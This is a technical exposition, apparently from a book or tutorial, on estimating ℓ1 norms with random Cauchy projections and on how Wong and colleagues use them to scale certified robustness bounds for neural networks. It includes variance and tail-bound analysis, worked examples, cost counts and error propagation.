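For large r, a sample median has variance 1/(4rf²), where f is the density at the true median. The density of |s| at d is 1/(πd), so the variance is π²d²/(4r). No unbiased estimator based on r Cauchy values can have a variance below 2d²/r, and the maximum-likelihood estimate attains this bound for large r. The bound is 8/π², or about 81%, of the median's variance, so the median needs 123 vectors to match the precision of maximum likelihood with 100.

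In the example with five dot products, the corrected estimates are 1.60 for the median, 1.22 for the geometric mean and 1.65 for maximum likelihood. The geometric mean is low because one of the dot products is close to zero, and a factor of 0.05 lowers the whole product.

The relative spread is the standard deviation divided by d. It is π/(2√r) for the median and geometric mean estimators, and √(2/r) for the maximum likelihood estimator. The table also gives the relative spread of an ℓ2 norm estimated from r Gaussian vectors, which is 1/√(2r).

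| r | Median or geometric mean | Maximum likelihood | ℓ2 norm, Gaussian vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 45% | 22% |
| 50 | 22% | 20% | 10% |
| 100 | 16% | 14% | 7% |
| 200 | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Halving the spread takes four times as many vectors. Estimating an ℓ1 norm with the median also takes about five times as many vectors (exactly π²/2) as estimating an ℓ2 norm with the same relative spread. The choice between the three estimators matters much less than the choice of r.

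### The median with few vectors

The formulas for large r are too optimistic when r is small. Li and colleagues give the exact average of the median estimate for odd r = 2m + 1. It is d multiplied by

b = ((2m + 1)!/(m!)²) ∫₀¹ tan(πt/2) (t − t²)ᵐ dt.

Here t = (2/π) arctan(z/d) is the probability that a value falls below z. For the median of r values, t is distributed symmetrically around one half, and the tangent converts it back into a value of |s|. The tangent gets steeper as t approaches 1, so values of t above one half raise the average more than values below it lower it, and b is always greater than 1. The same integral with the squared tangent gives the exact variance. Evaluating both integrals gives the following figures.

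| r | Average estimate divided by d | Exact relative spread | Relative spread from π/(2√r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.63 | infinite | 91% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 131% | 70% |
| 11 | 1.12 | 59% | 47% |
| 21 | 1.06 | 38% | 34% |
| 51 | 1.025 | 23% | 22% |
| 101 | 1.012 | 16% | 16% |

The median estimate has an infinite expected value when the number of vectors, r, is 1, and infinite variance when r is 3. Li and colleagues call the median severely biased up to r = 20 and its bias negligible beyond r = 50. The geometric mean is more accurate with few vectors. The mean squared error of the uncorrected median is 2.4 times that of the corrected geometric mean at r = 5 and 1.4 times at r = 11.

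The upward bias does not provide a reliable safety margin. Overestimating the norm makes J smaller and the certificate harder to obtain, but the bias comes from the size of the overestimates, not their number. For odd r, the median falls below d exactly when more than half of the values |sⱼ| do, and each does so with probability one half. A single estimate is therefore too low with probability one half, whatever odd r is used.

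Li and colleagues recommend dividing the median by b, which removes the bias and, because b is greater than 1, also reduces the variance. The drawback for certification is that more than half of the corrected estimates fall below the true norm. Wong and colleagues use the uncorrected median.

### Tail bounds

A standard deviation describes typical errors. A statement about many norms at once needs a limit on the probability of large errors, called a tail bound. In an earlier preprint of their paper, Li and colleagues prove that the corrected geometric mean exceeds (1 + η)d with probability at most

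exp(−rη²/(8(1 + η)))

for any relative error η between 0 and 1. The same expression limits the probability of an estimate below (1 − η)d, provided that r ≥ π²/(1.5η). This condition is mild, requiring 33 vectors for η = 0.2. It is there because the correction lowers every estimate by a fraction of about π²/(8r), which has to be small compared with η.

The usual way to prove such a bound, through the expected value of an exponential of the estimate, fails because that expected value is infinite. Li and colleagues use powers instead. For any t below r, the expected value of the estimate's t-th power is finite, and Markov's inequality limits the probability of exceeding (1 + η)d to that value divided by ((1 + η)d)ᵗ. They choose t = 4rη/π², which is close to the best choice for small η. This gives a bound of the form

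(cos(2η/π) · (1 + η)^(4η/π²))^(−r),

and a numerical check shows that it is never larger than the simpler expression with the constant 8.

The published version has sharper constants than the preprint. For the uncorrected geometric mean, the probability of an overestimate by the fraction η is at most exp(−rη²/G), where G is close to (π²/2)(1 + η) for small η. The bound for an underestimate has the same form, with G close to (π²/2)(1 − η). At η = 0.2, G is 5.95 for an overestimate and 3.98 for an underestimate, compared with 8(1 + η) = 9.6 in the preprint. Wong and colleagues base their high-probability certificates on the bound for underestimates.

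A simple tail bound for the median follows from a counting argument, although Li and colleagues, in the preprint, list the difficulty of deriving explicit tail bounds as a disadvantage of the median. For odd r, the median can exceed (1 + η)d only if more than half of the values |sⱼ| do. Each does so with probability q = 1 − (2/π) arctan(1 + η), which is less than one half, so a Chernoff bound for coin tosses shows that the median does so with probability at most (4q(1 − q))^(r/2). For small η this bound is about exp(−2rη²/π²), the same as for the geometric mean, so the two estimators are about equally reliable when r is large and η is small.

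### How r grows with the number of norms

A network needs many norms, at least one for every hidden unit after the first hidden layer. Suppose that N estimates must all have a relative error of at most η. The probability that at least one of them fails is no greater than the sum of their separate failure probabilities. This union bound holds even when the estimates are dependent, as they are when the same random vectors serve a whole layer. With two tails per estimate, the total is at most

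2N exp(−rη²/(8(1 + η))),

and it stays below a chosen δ if

r ≥ (8(1 + η)/η²) ln(2N/δ).

The table gives the r required for a relative error of 20% and a total failure probability of 1%.

| Number of norms N | r with the preprint's constant | r with the published constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,272 | 789 |
| 1,000 | 2,930 | 1,817 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,588 | 2,844 |

Going from a thousand norms to a million increases r by only about 57%, but r is already large for a thousand. For the small MNIST network of the previous section, guaranteeing the norms to within 20% this way would take more vectors than the exact bound, which needs about 905. The projection can use fewer vectors than the exact computation only on larger inputs, such as photographs with 150,528 coordinates.

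With a fixed r, the total computation for a convolutional network is proportional to the number of units n, which is the linear scaling that Wong and colleagues report. If all the estimates must be accurate together, r has to grow with ln N. Since N grows with n, the total is then proportional to n ln n, which is near-linear.

If r is fixed, some estimates will be far off. At r = 51, about three in ten medians differ from the true norm by more than 22%. The number of such errors grows in proportion to the network's width, and the largest error tends to grow as well. These errors matter less in training than in certification, where an underestimated norm may produce a certificate that the exact bound would not.

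### Origins and lower bounds

The technique comes from the study of data streams. A router may need the ℓ1 norm of a vector that has one entry per address, changes with every packet, and is too long to store. In 2000 Piotr Indyk proposed keeping r counters, each holding the dot product of the vector with a random Cauchy vector, and estimating the norm by the median of their absolute values. Because a dot product is linear, a change to one entry adds a multiple of that change to each counter. Johnson and Schechtman had already used projections with stable distributions in 1982, and Fama and Roll had estimated the scale of such distributions from sample quantiles in 1968.

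Kane, Nelson and Woodruff (2008), in *Revisiting Norm Estimation in Data Streams*, describe Indyk's algorithm as using on the order of 1/η² counters for a relative error of η. The main difficulty was storing the random numbers, which take up more space than the counters, so Indyk replaced them with the output of a pseudorandom generator. Storage is not a problem for a neural network, because the random matrix at the input has only 3,072 × 50 = 153,600 entries for a CIFAR-10 image and r = 50.

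Kane and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that reads the stream once can use much less memory. Their proof centers on a game in which Alice holds a string of 1/η² bits and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice turns her string into a stream, runs the algorithm on it and sends the contents of its memory to Bob, who continues the stream with his own updates. They can choose the updates so that the final norm is slightly above a threshold if Bob's bit is 1 and slightly below it if the bit is 0, with a relative gap of about η. Bob can therefore learn whichever bit he chose from an accurate estimate of the norm, which is possible only if the memory holds on the order of 1/η² bits. Combining many such games at different scales multiplies this bound by the logarithm of the product of the stream's length and its largest update.

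This result gives a lower bound on memory in bits, not directly on r. But if each counter has about as many bits as that logarithm, r must be at least on the order of 1/η², so Indyk's count is optimal up to a constant factor. The theorem concerns a single norm and a constant probability of success, so it leaves open whether the additional factor ln N is necessary.

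## Sending random vectors through the dual network

Wong and colleagues apply the median estimator to both computationally demanding terms of J, the ℓ1 norm and the sum over crossing units. Their Theorem 2 gives the two estimates, and Algorithm 1 carries the random vectors from layer to layer.

### The norm at the input

Let R be a matrix with r rows, each a random Cauchy vector with one entry per input coordinate. Up to sign, the dot products for all the units of layer i + 1 are the entries of

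Rν̂₁ = RW₁ᵀD₂W₂ᵀ … DᵢWᵢᵀ.

When a program multiplies from left to right, every product has r rows, however large the image is, so the program never forms ν̂₁. Each column of the final product holds one unit's r dot products, and the median of their absolute values estimates that unit's norm.

In the two-input network of the first section, the hidden units compute x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, with slopes of 0.625 and 0.875. The output subtracts the second unit from the first and adds a bias. The random vectors pass through the weights and slopes but not the bias. With r = 5, one possible set of draws gives the following values.

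| Random vector | At the hidden layer | After the slopes | At the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −1.1) | (1.5, −0.7) | (0.9375, −0.6125) | 1.55 |
| (−2.3, 0.2) | (−2.5, −2.1) | (−1.5625, −1.8375) | 0.275 |
| (0.9, 3.0) | (−2.1, 3.9) | (−1.3125, 3.4125) | −4.725 |
| (−0.1, −0.6) | (0.5, −0.7) | (0.3125, −0.6125) | 0.925 |
| (5.2, 1.2) | (4.0, 6.4) | (2.5, 5.6) | −3.1 |

The absolute values, in order, are 0.275, 0.925, 1.55, 3.1 and 4.725. Their median is 1.55, and the true norm is 1.75. With a perturbation radius of 0.2, the perturbation term of J becomes −0.31 instead of −0.35.

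This small network gains nothing, since the exact norm needs only two vectors and the estimate used five.

### The sum over crossing units

The other expensive term of J is Σ ℓⱼ max(νⱼ, 0), where j runs over the crossing units of a hidden layer. It contains positive parts where the estimator needs absolute values, but the two are related by

max(ν, 0) = (|ν| + ν)/2.

The lower activation bound ℓ of a crossing unit is negative, so ℓ|ν| = −|ℓν|, and the term becomes

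Σ ℓⱼ max(νⱼ, 0) = ½(−Σ |ℓⱼνⱼ| + Σ ℓⱼνⱼ).

The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm of a vector with entries ℓⱼνⱼ, which can be estimated using random Cauchy vectors. The signed sum can be computed with one additional vector, without random error.

The program must also multiply each νⱼ by ℓⱼ without computing the νⱼ. In their appendix, Wong and colleagues again use linearity to do this, since scaling the rows of a matrix has the same effect as scaling the entries of the vector that multiplies it. The program draws a random vector with one entry per unit of the hidden layer, multiplies the entry of each crossing unit by its ℓ, and sets all other entries to zero. It then sends the result through the slopes and the remaining layers. It computes the signed sum the same way, with a vector of ones in place of the random vector.

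In the two-input network both hidden units cross, with ℓ = (−0.3, −0.1) and ν₂ = (−0.625, 0.875). The products ℓⱼνⱼ are 0.1875 and −0.0875. Their sum is 0.1 and the sum of their absolute values is 0.275, so the term is ½(−0.275 + 0.1) = −0.0875, as in the direct calculation. To estimate the term, we reuse the five random vectors from the table, though a real program would draw new ones. The first, (0.4, −1.1), becomes (−0.12, 0.11) after scaling by ℓ, (−0.075, 0.09625) after the slopes and −0.17125 at the output. The other four give absolute values of about 0.449, 0.094, 0.034 and 0.870. The median of the five absolute values, 0.171, is our estimate of the sum of absolute values. It is well below the true 0.275, and the estimated term is ½(−0.171 + 0.1) ≈ −0.036.

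Such an estimate can even have the wrong sign. The true term is never positive, but the estimate would have been positive if the median had been below 0.1. A simple safeguard would be to replace the median with the absolute value of the signed sum whenever the median is smaller, because a sum of absolute values is never less than the absolute value of the sum. Algorithm 1 does not include this step.

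### Two definitions of the scaling vector

Theorem 2 describes the scaling with a vector d, and the definition of d printed there contradicts the derivation. According to the theorem, Wong and colleagues set dⱼ to zero for crossing units and to uⱼ/(uⱼ − ℓⱼ) for all others. The derivation in the appendix gives

dⱼ = ℓⱼ if unit j crosses, and dⱼ = 0 otherwise.

The derivation is right. With the theorem's d, the crossing units would contribute nothing to a sum meant to include only them. In the two-input network, d would be (0, 0), the loss from the relaxation would vanish, and J would rise from 0.0625 to 0.15, above the true worst-case margin of 0.1. The fraction u/(u − ℓ) is the slope of a crossing unit. The random vector is already multiplied by the diagonal matrix of these slopes, so the printed definition may come from confusing d with the slopes.

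Wong's 2020 thesis repeats the error. It states the theorem with the same d and ends the proof by equating diag(d)R with the derivation's scaled random matrix, which is correct only for the derivation's d. Both versions also describe the procedure in words as zeroing the columns of the crossing units, but the columns of the other units must be zero instead. Algorithm 1 has a smaller misprint. The right-hand side of its update refers to vectors that started at the current layer, which do not exist yet, instead of those that started at earlier layers.

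### Centre and half-width

A hidden unit needs a lower and an upper activation bound, and the same projections supply both. For the upper bound, max(ν, 0) changes to max(−ν, 0), which only flips the sign of the signed sum. Write ψ for the contribution of the unperturbed input and the biases, sᵢ for the signed sum of hidden layer i and aᵢ for its sum of absolute values. The two bounds are then

centre ± half-width,

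with centre = ψ + ½Σᵢ sᵢ and half-width = ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + ½Σᵢ aᵢ.

The interval for the two-input network's output has centre 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 and half-width 0.35 + 0.1375 = 0.4875, so it is [0.0625, 1.0375]. Its lower end is J from the first section.

Once the slopes of the earlier layers are fixed, the centre is computed exactly from ordinary vectors, so all the random error is in the half-width. The centre equals the value the network would compute at x if each crossing ReLU were replaced by the line midway between the two parallel lines of its relaxation. The estimated half-width is a sum of medians of absolute values, so it cannot be negative, and the lower bound never exceeds the upper one.

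With the estimates above, the half-width is 0.31 + 0.086 = 0.396 and the interval is [0.154, 0.946]. The output's true range over the ball is [0.1, 0.9]. The upper end is a valid bound, but the lower end is not, because some perturbation brings the margin down to 0.1.

### From one layer to the next

Algorithm 1, as printed, takes the activation bounds as given and returns only the medians at the last layer. To certify an image, a program has to find the activation bounds as it goes, in the same order as Wong and Kolter do in the exact method. Combining the two algorithms gives these steps:

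1. Compute the activation bounds of the first hidden layer from W₁, and from them the slopes D₂.
2. Draw r Cauchy vectors at the input and multiply them by W₁ᵀ.
3. At the current hidden layer, draw r new Cauchy vectors, scale them by d, and add d itself as the vector for the signed sum.
4. Multiply all the vectors, old and new, by the slopes and weights that lead to the next layer.
5. Take the medians there, compute each unit's centre and half-width, and use the resulting activation bounds to set the next slopes.
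6. Repeat from step 3 until the vectors reach the logits.

The vectors are grouped by starting layer, and each group has its own median. A unit in the third hidden layer therefore needs three medians, one for the input norm and one for each of the two hidden layers before it. For the small MNIST network with hidden layers of 3,136, 1,568 and 100 units, Wong and colleagues count 3,136 + 2 × 1,568 + 3 × 100 = 6,572 estimates. This total includes the norms for the first hidden layer, which don't need to be estimated because passing one vector of ones through a copy of the layer, with each weight replaced by its absolute value, gives them all exactly.

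Because of step 5, an underestimated norm can cause a unit to be misclassified. Suppose the output of the two-input network fed another ReLU and its bias were 0.58 instead of 0.7, which would move all the intervals down by 0.12. The true range would be [−0.02, 0.78] and the exact method's interval [−0.0575, 0.9175]. Both contain zero, so the exact method would correctly treat the unit as crossing and give it a slope of 0.94. The projected interval would be [0.034, 0.826]. A program using it would treat the unit as always on, give it a slope of 1 and include no relaxation loss for it in any later layer, even though some perturbations switch the unit off.

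Errors in activation bounds have different effects from errors in the final norm. If the activation bounds are exact and random vectors estimate only the norms for the margins, the dual network still produces a feasible ν, and the only error is in evaluating J. If an estimated activation interval is too narrow, the triangle built on it no longer covers the unit's behaviour, so the linear program is no longer a relaxation of the network. An interval that is too wide loosens the later bounds but keeps them valid.

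Reusing the random vectors also weakens the statistical argument. The estimator requires R to be independent of v. This holds for the second hidden layer if the slopes of the first are exact. But the medians at the second hidden layer determine D₃, which is part of the columns v for the third, so from the third layer on, v depends on the random vectors that multiply it. Drawing new vectors at the input for every layer would restore independence, but each new set would have to be sent through all the earlier layers.

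### Gradients through the median

Training requires the derivative of J with respect to the weights. For a single unit, the median of the absolute values equals |v·R*|, where R* is the random vector that produced the middle value. A small change in v does not affect the ranking, so the gradient of the estimate with respect to v is R* times the sign of v·R* and does not depend on the other r − 1 vectors. The gradient of the exact norm is sign(v), a vector of ones and minus ones.

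In the five-draw example, v = (0.25, 1.5) and the middle value came from (0.4, −1.1), for which v·R* = −1.55. The gradient of the estimate is (−0.4, 1.1), while the exact gradient is (1, 1). A training step based on this draw would correctly shrink the second coefficient but wrongly enlarge the first.

The expected median is b‖v‖₁ for every v, where b is the bias factor of the median estimator, so the expected gradient is b times the exact one and points in the same direction. With r = 5 the expected gradient is (1.31, 1.31), and with about 50 vectors b is close to 1.02. The algorithm draws new random vectors each time, so the errors of successive training steps tend to cancel, much like minibatch noise.

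Wong and colleagues say that the method saves memory because the gradient only has to pass through the median entries. At the layer where the program takes the medians, only one of the r values for each unit receives a gradient. But different units have their medians in different rows, and each unit of the previous layer usually feeds several of them, so one layer further back the gradient has generally spread over all r rows. Most of the saving comes from keeping only r rows. Between the first two hidden layers of the small MNIST network, the projection with r = 50 keeps a matrix of 50 × 1,568 entries per image. For a minibatch of 50 images, these matrices take about 16 megabytes instead of almost a gigabyte. With r = 10, training this network took less than 700 megabytes in all.

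### Counting the work

In a network of L layers, counting the input, a vector that starts at the input passes through L − 1 weight matrices. A vector that starts at hidden layer i passes through L − i of them. With r random vectors from each starting layer, the number of multiplications of a vector by a layer's weights is

r((L − 1) + (L − 2) + … + 1) = rL(L − 1)/2,

plus (L − 1)(L − 2)/2 for the signed sums. An ordinary evaluation needs L − 1.

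Input size and network width change the work per multiplication but don't affect this count. At fixed r and depth, the total work for a convolutional network is therefore linear in input size and width. With dense layers, it grows as n², compared with n³ for the exact bound.

The sum grows quadratically with the depth L because each layer starts new vectors that pass through all later layers. The small MNIST network has L = 5, so r = 50 requires 500 multiplications for the random vectors and 6 for the signed sums, about 127 times as many as the 4 in an ordinary evaluation. A network with L = 10 would require 2,250 and 36, which is 254 times as many as the 9 in its ordinary evaluation. Wong and colleagues describe the method as "only a constant multiple times the cost of traditional training", which is accurate for networks of the same depth.

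The table below compares the number of vectors that reach the last layer with the number in the exact method. The exact column repeats the earlier counts for trained networks, which are based on measurements by Tjeng and colleagues.

| Network | Hidden layers | Exact bound | Projected, r = 10 | Projected, r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 3 | 905 | 43 | 203 |
| MNIST, large | 6 | 1,096 | 76 | 356 |
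| CIFAR-10, small | 3 | 3,443 | 43 | 203 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the input. In the hidden layers of the small MNIST network, the exact bound starts 121 vectors, one per crossing unit, while the projection with r = 50 starts 153. Once training has made crossing units rare, computing the hidden layers' terms exactly and using random vectors only at the input would take fewer vectors (171 in total for this network) and leave no random error in the relaxation terms. Early in training, when many more units cross, random vectors save work in the hidden layers too.

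The quadratic growth with depth is also avoidable. The half-width ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + ½Σᵢ aᵢ is the ℓ1 norm of the vector formed by joining εν̂₁ to the products ½ℓⱼνⱼ from all the hidden layers. A program could therefore start with r Cauchy vectors multiplied by ε and, at each hidden layer, add new Cauchy entries, scaled by ½d, to the vectors being propagated. By 1-stability, each value that reaches a unit is a Cauchy variable whose scale is the whole half-width, so a single median estimates it. The program would never propagate more than r random vectors at a time, and the total would be r(L − 1) multiplications, which is linear in depth. The estimate would be somewhat noisier than a sum of separate medians, whose errors partly cancel. Algorithm 1 keeps the groups separate, which adds the factor of L/2 to its number of multiplications.

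### The benchmark on a convolutional layer

A reviewer of the paper by Wong and colleagues objected that it claimed linear scaling without an experiment to show it, and asked how good the median estimates were. The appendix contains an experiment on scaling. Wong and colleagues computed the bounds for a single convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters on one Titan X GPU, using ten MNIST-sized images processed one at a time. They increased the number of hidden units by adding filters and averaged the times over ten runs.

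The exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units (52,800 according to the caption of the plots, 50,280 according to the text). With 50 random vectors, the time grew linearly by 2.26 × 10⁻⁷ seconds per hidden unit and reached 0.96 seconds at 4,202,240 units, or 5,360 filters on a 28 × 28 image. At that rate, a network of the size where the exact method failed would take about 0.012 seconds.

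The exact method appears to have run at or near its worst case, in which every hidden unit starts its own vector, because it failed at about the network size this case predicts. In this case, the method needs a square matrix with one row and one column per hidden unit. For 52,800 units, the matrix has 2.8 billion entries and takes up 11.2 gigabytes in single precision, nearly all of the graphics card's 12 gigabytes. For 4.2 million units, it would take up about 71 terabytes.

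The experiment confirms that time is proportional to width over a range of millions of units. It used only one convolutional layer, so it could not show the growth with depth. Adding filters left the input at 784 coordinates, so the measured advantage comes from the hidden units, not the image size.

### Networks that qualify

The projection requires every layer of the dual network to be linear, with the same linear map for every unit being bounded. For ReLUs, the fixed slope ensures this. If a verifier chose each α to improve a particular bound, as α-CROWN does, a crossing unit could have different slopes when the verifier bounds different units of a later layer. No single product RW₁ᵀD₂W₂ᵀ … would then contain the right dot products for all of those later units. Wong and colleagues accept looser bounds so that they can compute them faster.

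Other activation functions also work if their relaxation has parallel sides. The appendix covers the hard tanh, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips the rest to −1 or 1. If a unit's activation bounds are −u and u with u > 1, the function lies between two lines of slope 2/(1 + u) that are equally far from the origin. The dual layer multiplies by this slope, and the relaxation loss is (u − 1)/(u + 1) times an absolute value, so the median estimates it without a signed sum. If the activation bounds are not symmetric about zero, the tightest lines above and below have different slopes. Widening the interval until it is symmetric makes the layer linear again but loosens the bound.

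Batch normalisation rescales and shifts a layer's values. It is linear at test time because its mean and variance are then fixed. During training they depend on the whole minibatch, including the other images' perturbations. The theory does not cover this dependence, so Wong and colleagues use the current batch's statistics as a heuristic. They found that batch normalisation may help training converge but makes the bound worse, because it moves the values before the ReLUs towards zero, so more units have inputs that can cross zero under perturbation.

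Skip connections pose no difficulty. In a residual network, the input of a block of layers is added to the block's output. If zⱼ feeds both the next layer and a later layer i, the dual network runs the same connections backwards and adds the two contributions:

νⱼ = Wⱼᵀνⱼ₊₁ + νᵢ.

The random vectors travel forwards, so for a skip connection the program keeps a copy of them at the start of the block and adds it at the end. This takes extra storage but no extra random vectors. The program must add the signed values before taking the median. For example, if an input coordinate reaches a unit with coefficient 0.75 through the block and −1 over the skip connection, its true coefficient is −0.25, which contributes 0.25 to the norm. Taking separate medians for the two paths would estimate that contribution as 1.75.

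Wong and colleagues automate the construction for arbitrary combinations of such layers in a procedure called AutoDual. Each type of layer supplies its linear map and its contribution to J, and the program assembles the dual network from these, much as automatic differentiation assembles a gradient. AutoDual can start from any matrix in place of the identity, such as a single vector for the biases or r random rows for a norm. According to the documentation of an early version of the code, reproduced on the open-source index ecosyste.ms, a new type of layer has to provide both its linear map and the transpose. The software computes the exact bound by default. One option sets r, and another switches to the median.

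The same documentation lists a variant of the exact bound for pixels that must stay between 0 and 1, but no projected version. Theorem 2 could be adapted to provide one. A black pixel with value 0 and perturbation radius 0.1 can move only within [0, 0.1], an interval with centre 0.05 and half-width 0.05. Replacing x with the centres of these intervals, and scaling each random entry by its pixel's half-width instead of scaling the norm by ε, gives the tighter bound with the same number of vectors. This would help most on images such as MNIST digits, where most of the background is completely black.

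### Perturbations in the ℓ2 norm

For ℓ2 perturbations, Gaussian vectors replace Cauchy vectors only in the input term. The loss at crossing units comes from the triangle relaxation rather than the attacker's norm, so it still contains a sum of absolute values. A fully projected bound for ℓ2 perturbations therefore needs Gaussian vectors at the input and Cauchy vectors in the hidden layers.

For their ℓ2 experiments, Wong and colleagues chose radii that give the Euclidean ball about the same volume as the cube used before. Their approximate conversion multiplies ε by √(m/π), where m is the number of input coordinates. For MNIST at ε = 0.1 this gives 1.58, roughly half the smallest distance between any two digits in the data set, which is at least 3.24. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 they used 36/255, which corresponds to m = 1,024, the number of pixels. If m counts all three colour values of each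 pixel, it is 3,072 and the radius would be about 63/255, so the ball used for CIFAR-10 was smaller than the stated rule implies.

On MNIST, the small network reached a robust error of 56.48% when trained with the exact bound and 56.32% when trained with projections. Its error on unperturbed test images was 11.86% with the exact bound and 13.11% with projections. On CIFAR-10, where all training used projections, robust error fell from 53.73% for the small network to 49.40% for the large one and 48.04% for the residual one.

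## How far the projected bound is from the exact one

Three losses separate a network's true worst-case margin from the projected bound. The relaxation gap is the distance from the true worst case down to the optimum of the linear program. The slope loss is the distance from that optimum down to J, which is usually lower because the fixed slope is only one feasible choice of the α's. The projection error is the difference between the projected bound and J.

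The relaxation gap and the slope loss can only lower the bound, so J is always conservative. The projection error can raise or lower the bound, because the median estimate is about as likely to fall below the true norm as above it.

The two-input network of the first section, with perturbation radius 0.2, shows all three.

| Quantity | Value | Change from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| True worst-case margin | 0.1 | |
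| Optimum of the linear program | 0.0875 | −0.0125 |
| Exact bound J, fixed slope | 0.0625 | −0.025 |
| Projected bound, r = 50 | 0.0625 ± 0.078 | either sign |

The spread in the last line comes from the input norm alone. The perturbation term of J is 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35, and the variance formula of Li and colleagues gives a relative standard deviation of 22% for a median of 50 values. The spread is therefore 0.078, about twice the other two losses combined. With 51 vectors (an odd number makes the probabilities easy to calculate), the projected bound exceeds the true worst-case margin in about 30% of draws and is negative in about 23%. Reducing the spread to 0.0375, the sum of the other two losses, would take about 215 vectors.

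### What the error is proportional to

Suppose for the moment that all activation bounds are exact. Let η₁ be the relative error of the estimated input norm and ηᵢ that of the estimated sum of absolute values aᵢ for hidden layer i. The projection error is then

−ε‖ν̂₁‖₁η₁ − ½Σᵢ aᵢηᵢ.

In the example, the size of the second term is ½ × 0.275 = 0.1375, and 22% of that is 0.031. The two medians use separate random vectors, so their errors are independent and partly cancel. The combined spread is √(0.078² + 0.031²), about 0.084, or 17% of the half-width of 0.4875.

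The error therefore grows with the half-width, regardless of the size of J. Since J is the centre minus the half-width, the bound changes sign when the error moves the estimated half-width past the centre. In the example, the centre is 0.55, so overestimating the half-width by 13% is enough to lose the certificate. An image whose centre is twice its half-width would lose the certificate only if the estimate reached twice the true half-width.

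If no unit crosses, the half-width is ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, and a relative error of η has the same effect as changing the radius from ε to (1 + η)ε. A test at radius 0.1 with 50 random vectors is then equivalent to an exact test at an unknown radius, usually between 0.08 and 0.12.

How much this error matters depends on how many images are close to the limit. Wong and Kolter used Newton's method to find the largest radius at which J certifies each MNIST test image. For correctly classified images, this radius was around 0.007 after ordinary training and around 0.1 after training with the bound at radius 0.1. These figures suggest that many images have a certified radius just above the training radius. If so, an error of 22% could change many certificates.

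Having several classes makes the projected bound slightly more pessimistic. A digit is certified only if all nine margins are positive, so certification depends on the lowest one. Random errors lower the minimum of several similar numbers on average, even if they don't change the average of each number.

### How errors travel through the layers

The activation bounds of the first hidden layer are exact, so random errors first appear in the second. Consider a unit there whose activation interval has centre m and half-width w. Its bounds are u = m + w and ℓ = m − w, and its slope u/(u − ℓ) is

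½ + m/(2w).

Overestimating w moves the slope towards one half. Underestimating it moves the slope towards 0 or 1, until w falls below |m| and the program treats the unit as always off or always on. The strip that encloses the ReLU has the height

−uℓ/(u − ℓ) = (w² − m²)/(2w),

which determines how much the unit can lower the bounds of later layers.

For a unit centred on zero, the strip's height is w/2, so it has the same relative error as w. Units whose interval has an end near zero are much more sensitive. The additional ReLU in the previous section, whose input is the example's output shifted down by 0.12, has m = 0.43, w = 0.4875 and a strip 0.054 high. If the estimate of w is one standard deviation (17%) too high, the interval becomes [−0.14, 1.00] and the height more than doubles, to 0.124. If the estimate is one standard deviation too low, the interval becomes [0.03, 0.83], so the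 unit counts as always on and the strip disappears, along with the unit's relaxation loss.

Training with the bound may leave many units in this sensitive region. Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of crossing units in Wong and Kolter's MNIST network rises sharply just beyond the training radius, which implies that many units have intervals that end just short of zero. Small overestimates would make these units cross. Underestimates would stop some of the 121 units that cross at radius 0.1 from crossing, but many more units seem to lie just outside the crossing set than just inside it, so the projection probably adds more crossing units than it removes. However, Wong and Kolter trained this network with exact bounds, and one trained with random vectors might keep its units further from zero.

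Errors within a layer are also correlated, because all its units share the same random vectors. In a vector of 784 standard Cauchy entries, one for each pixel, the largest absolute value exceeds 720 about half the time. If a unit gives every pixel the same weight, an entry of that size contributes a term to the dot product about nine tenths as large as the unit's whole norm. The same entry also affects the dot product of every other unit that depends on that pixel.

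The relative errors of two units are identical if their columns of ν̂₁ are proportional, and independent if the units share no input coordinate and the slopes are fixed. In an early convolutional layer, units far apart in the image depend on separate patches of pixels, so their errors are independent when the slopes are fixed. Units in a fully connected layer usually depend on the whole image, so their errors are usually not independent.

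This correlation determines how well errors average out in later sums. If 100 units contribute equally to a sum and each contribution has an independent relative error of 22%, the sum has a relative error of about 2.2%. If all 100 have the same error, the sum's relative error is still 22%. Real layers fall between these cases, and adding units to a layer doesn't necessarily make its total more accurate.

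The median's upward bias is the only part of the error with a consistent direction. With 11 vectors, the bias in the estimated input norm alone lowers the average projected bound in the two-input example from 0.0625 to about 0.02. In a deep network, the widened activation bounds are also used to calculate the next layer's norms, and the estimates of those norms are biased upward too.

### What is proved about the accumulated error

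The statistics of a single estimated norm are well understood, but for a whole network Wong and colleagues prove only a one-sided guarantee. They replace each estimate with a somewhat larger number, chosen so that, by the union bound, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that none of these numbers is below the true norm it estimates. When this holds, the activation intervals of the second hidden layer contain the units' true ranges, so the relaxation built on them is valid, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the logits. The proof covers the geometric mean but not the median, and it assumes independence that fails from the third hidden layer on.

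This argument controls the direction of the errors but not their size, so it doesn't limit the distance between the projected bound and the exact one. The tail bounds of Li and colleagues don't limit it either, because they apply to one fixed vector at a time. A limit for the whole network would have to account for how each error affects the later slopes, the set of crossing units and the factors ℓ in the relaxation terms.

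Wider activation bounds don't always lower J. For example, a crossing unit with interval [−0.5, 0.3] has a fixed slope of 0.375. Suppose that the margin increases with this unit's output, so that J uses the lower line, and that the worst input puts the unit at 0.3. The lower line gives 0.1125 there. Widening the interval to [−0.6, 0.4] raises the slope to 0.4 and the lower line to 0.12, which is closer to the true output of 0.3. J rises and remains valid. The projected bound can therefore be higher than the exact one even when every norm is overestimated.

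Salman and colleagues note that, in the exact method, loose bounds in early layers further loosen the bounds in later layers, and that this may be a problem for very deep or recurrent networks. Projection errors pass through the same recursion, but they can also make the intervals too narrow.

### The measured error of single norms

Wong and colleagues measured the estimator's accuracy on single convolutional layers, one untrained and one trained with the robust bound. They plotted histograms of the median's relative error with 10, 50 and 100 random vectors. The errors shrank in both layers as the number of vectors grew. Wong and colleagues describe the distribution as normal and without degenerate cases, in agreement with the theory.

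The histograms for the two layers agree because, by 1-stability, the relative error has the same distribution for any fixed weights. They are therefore mainly a check that the program and its random numbers work as intended.

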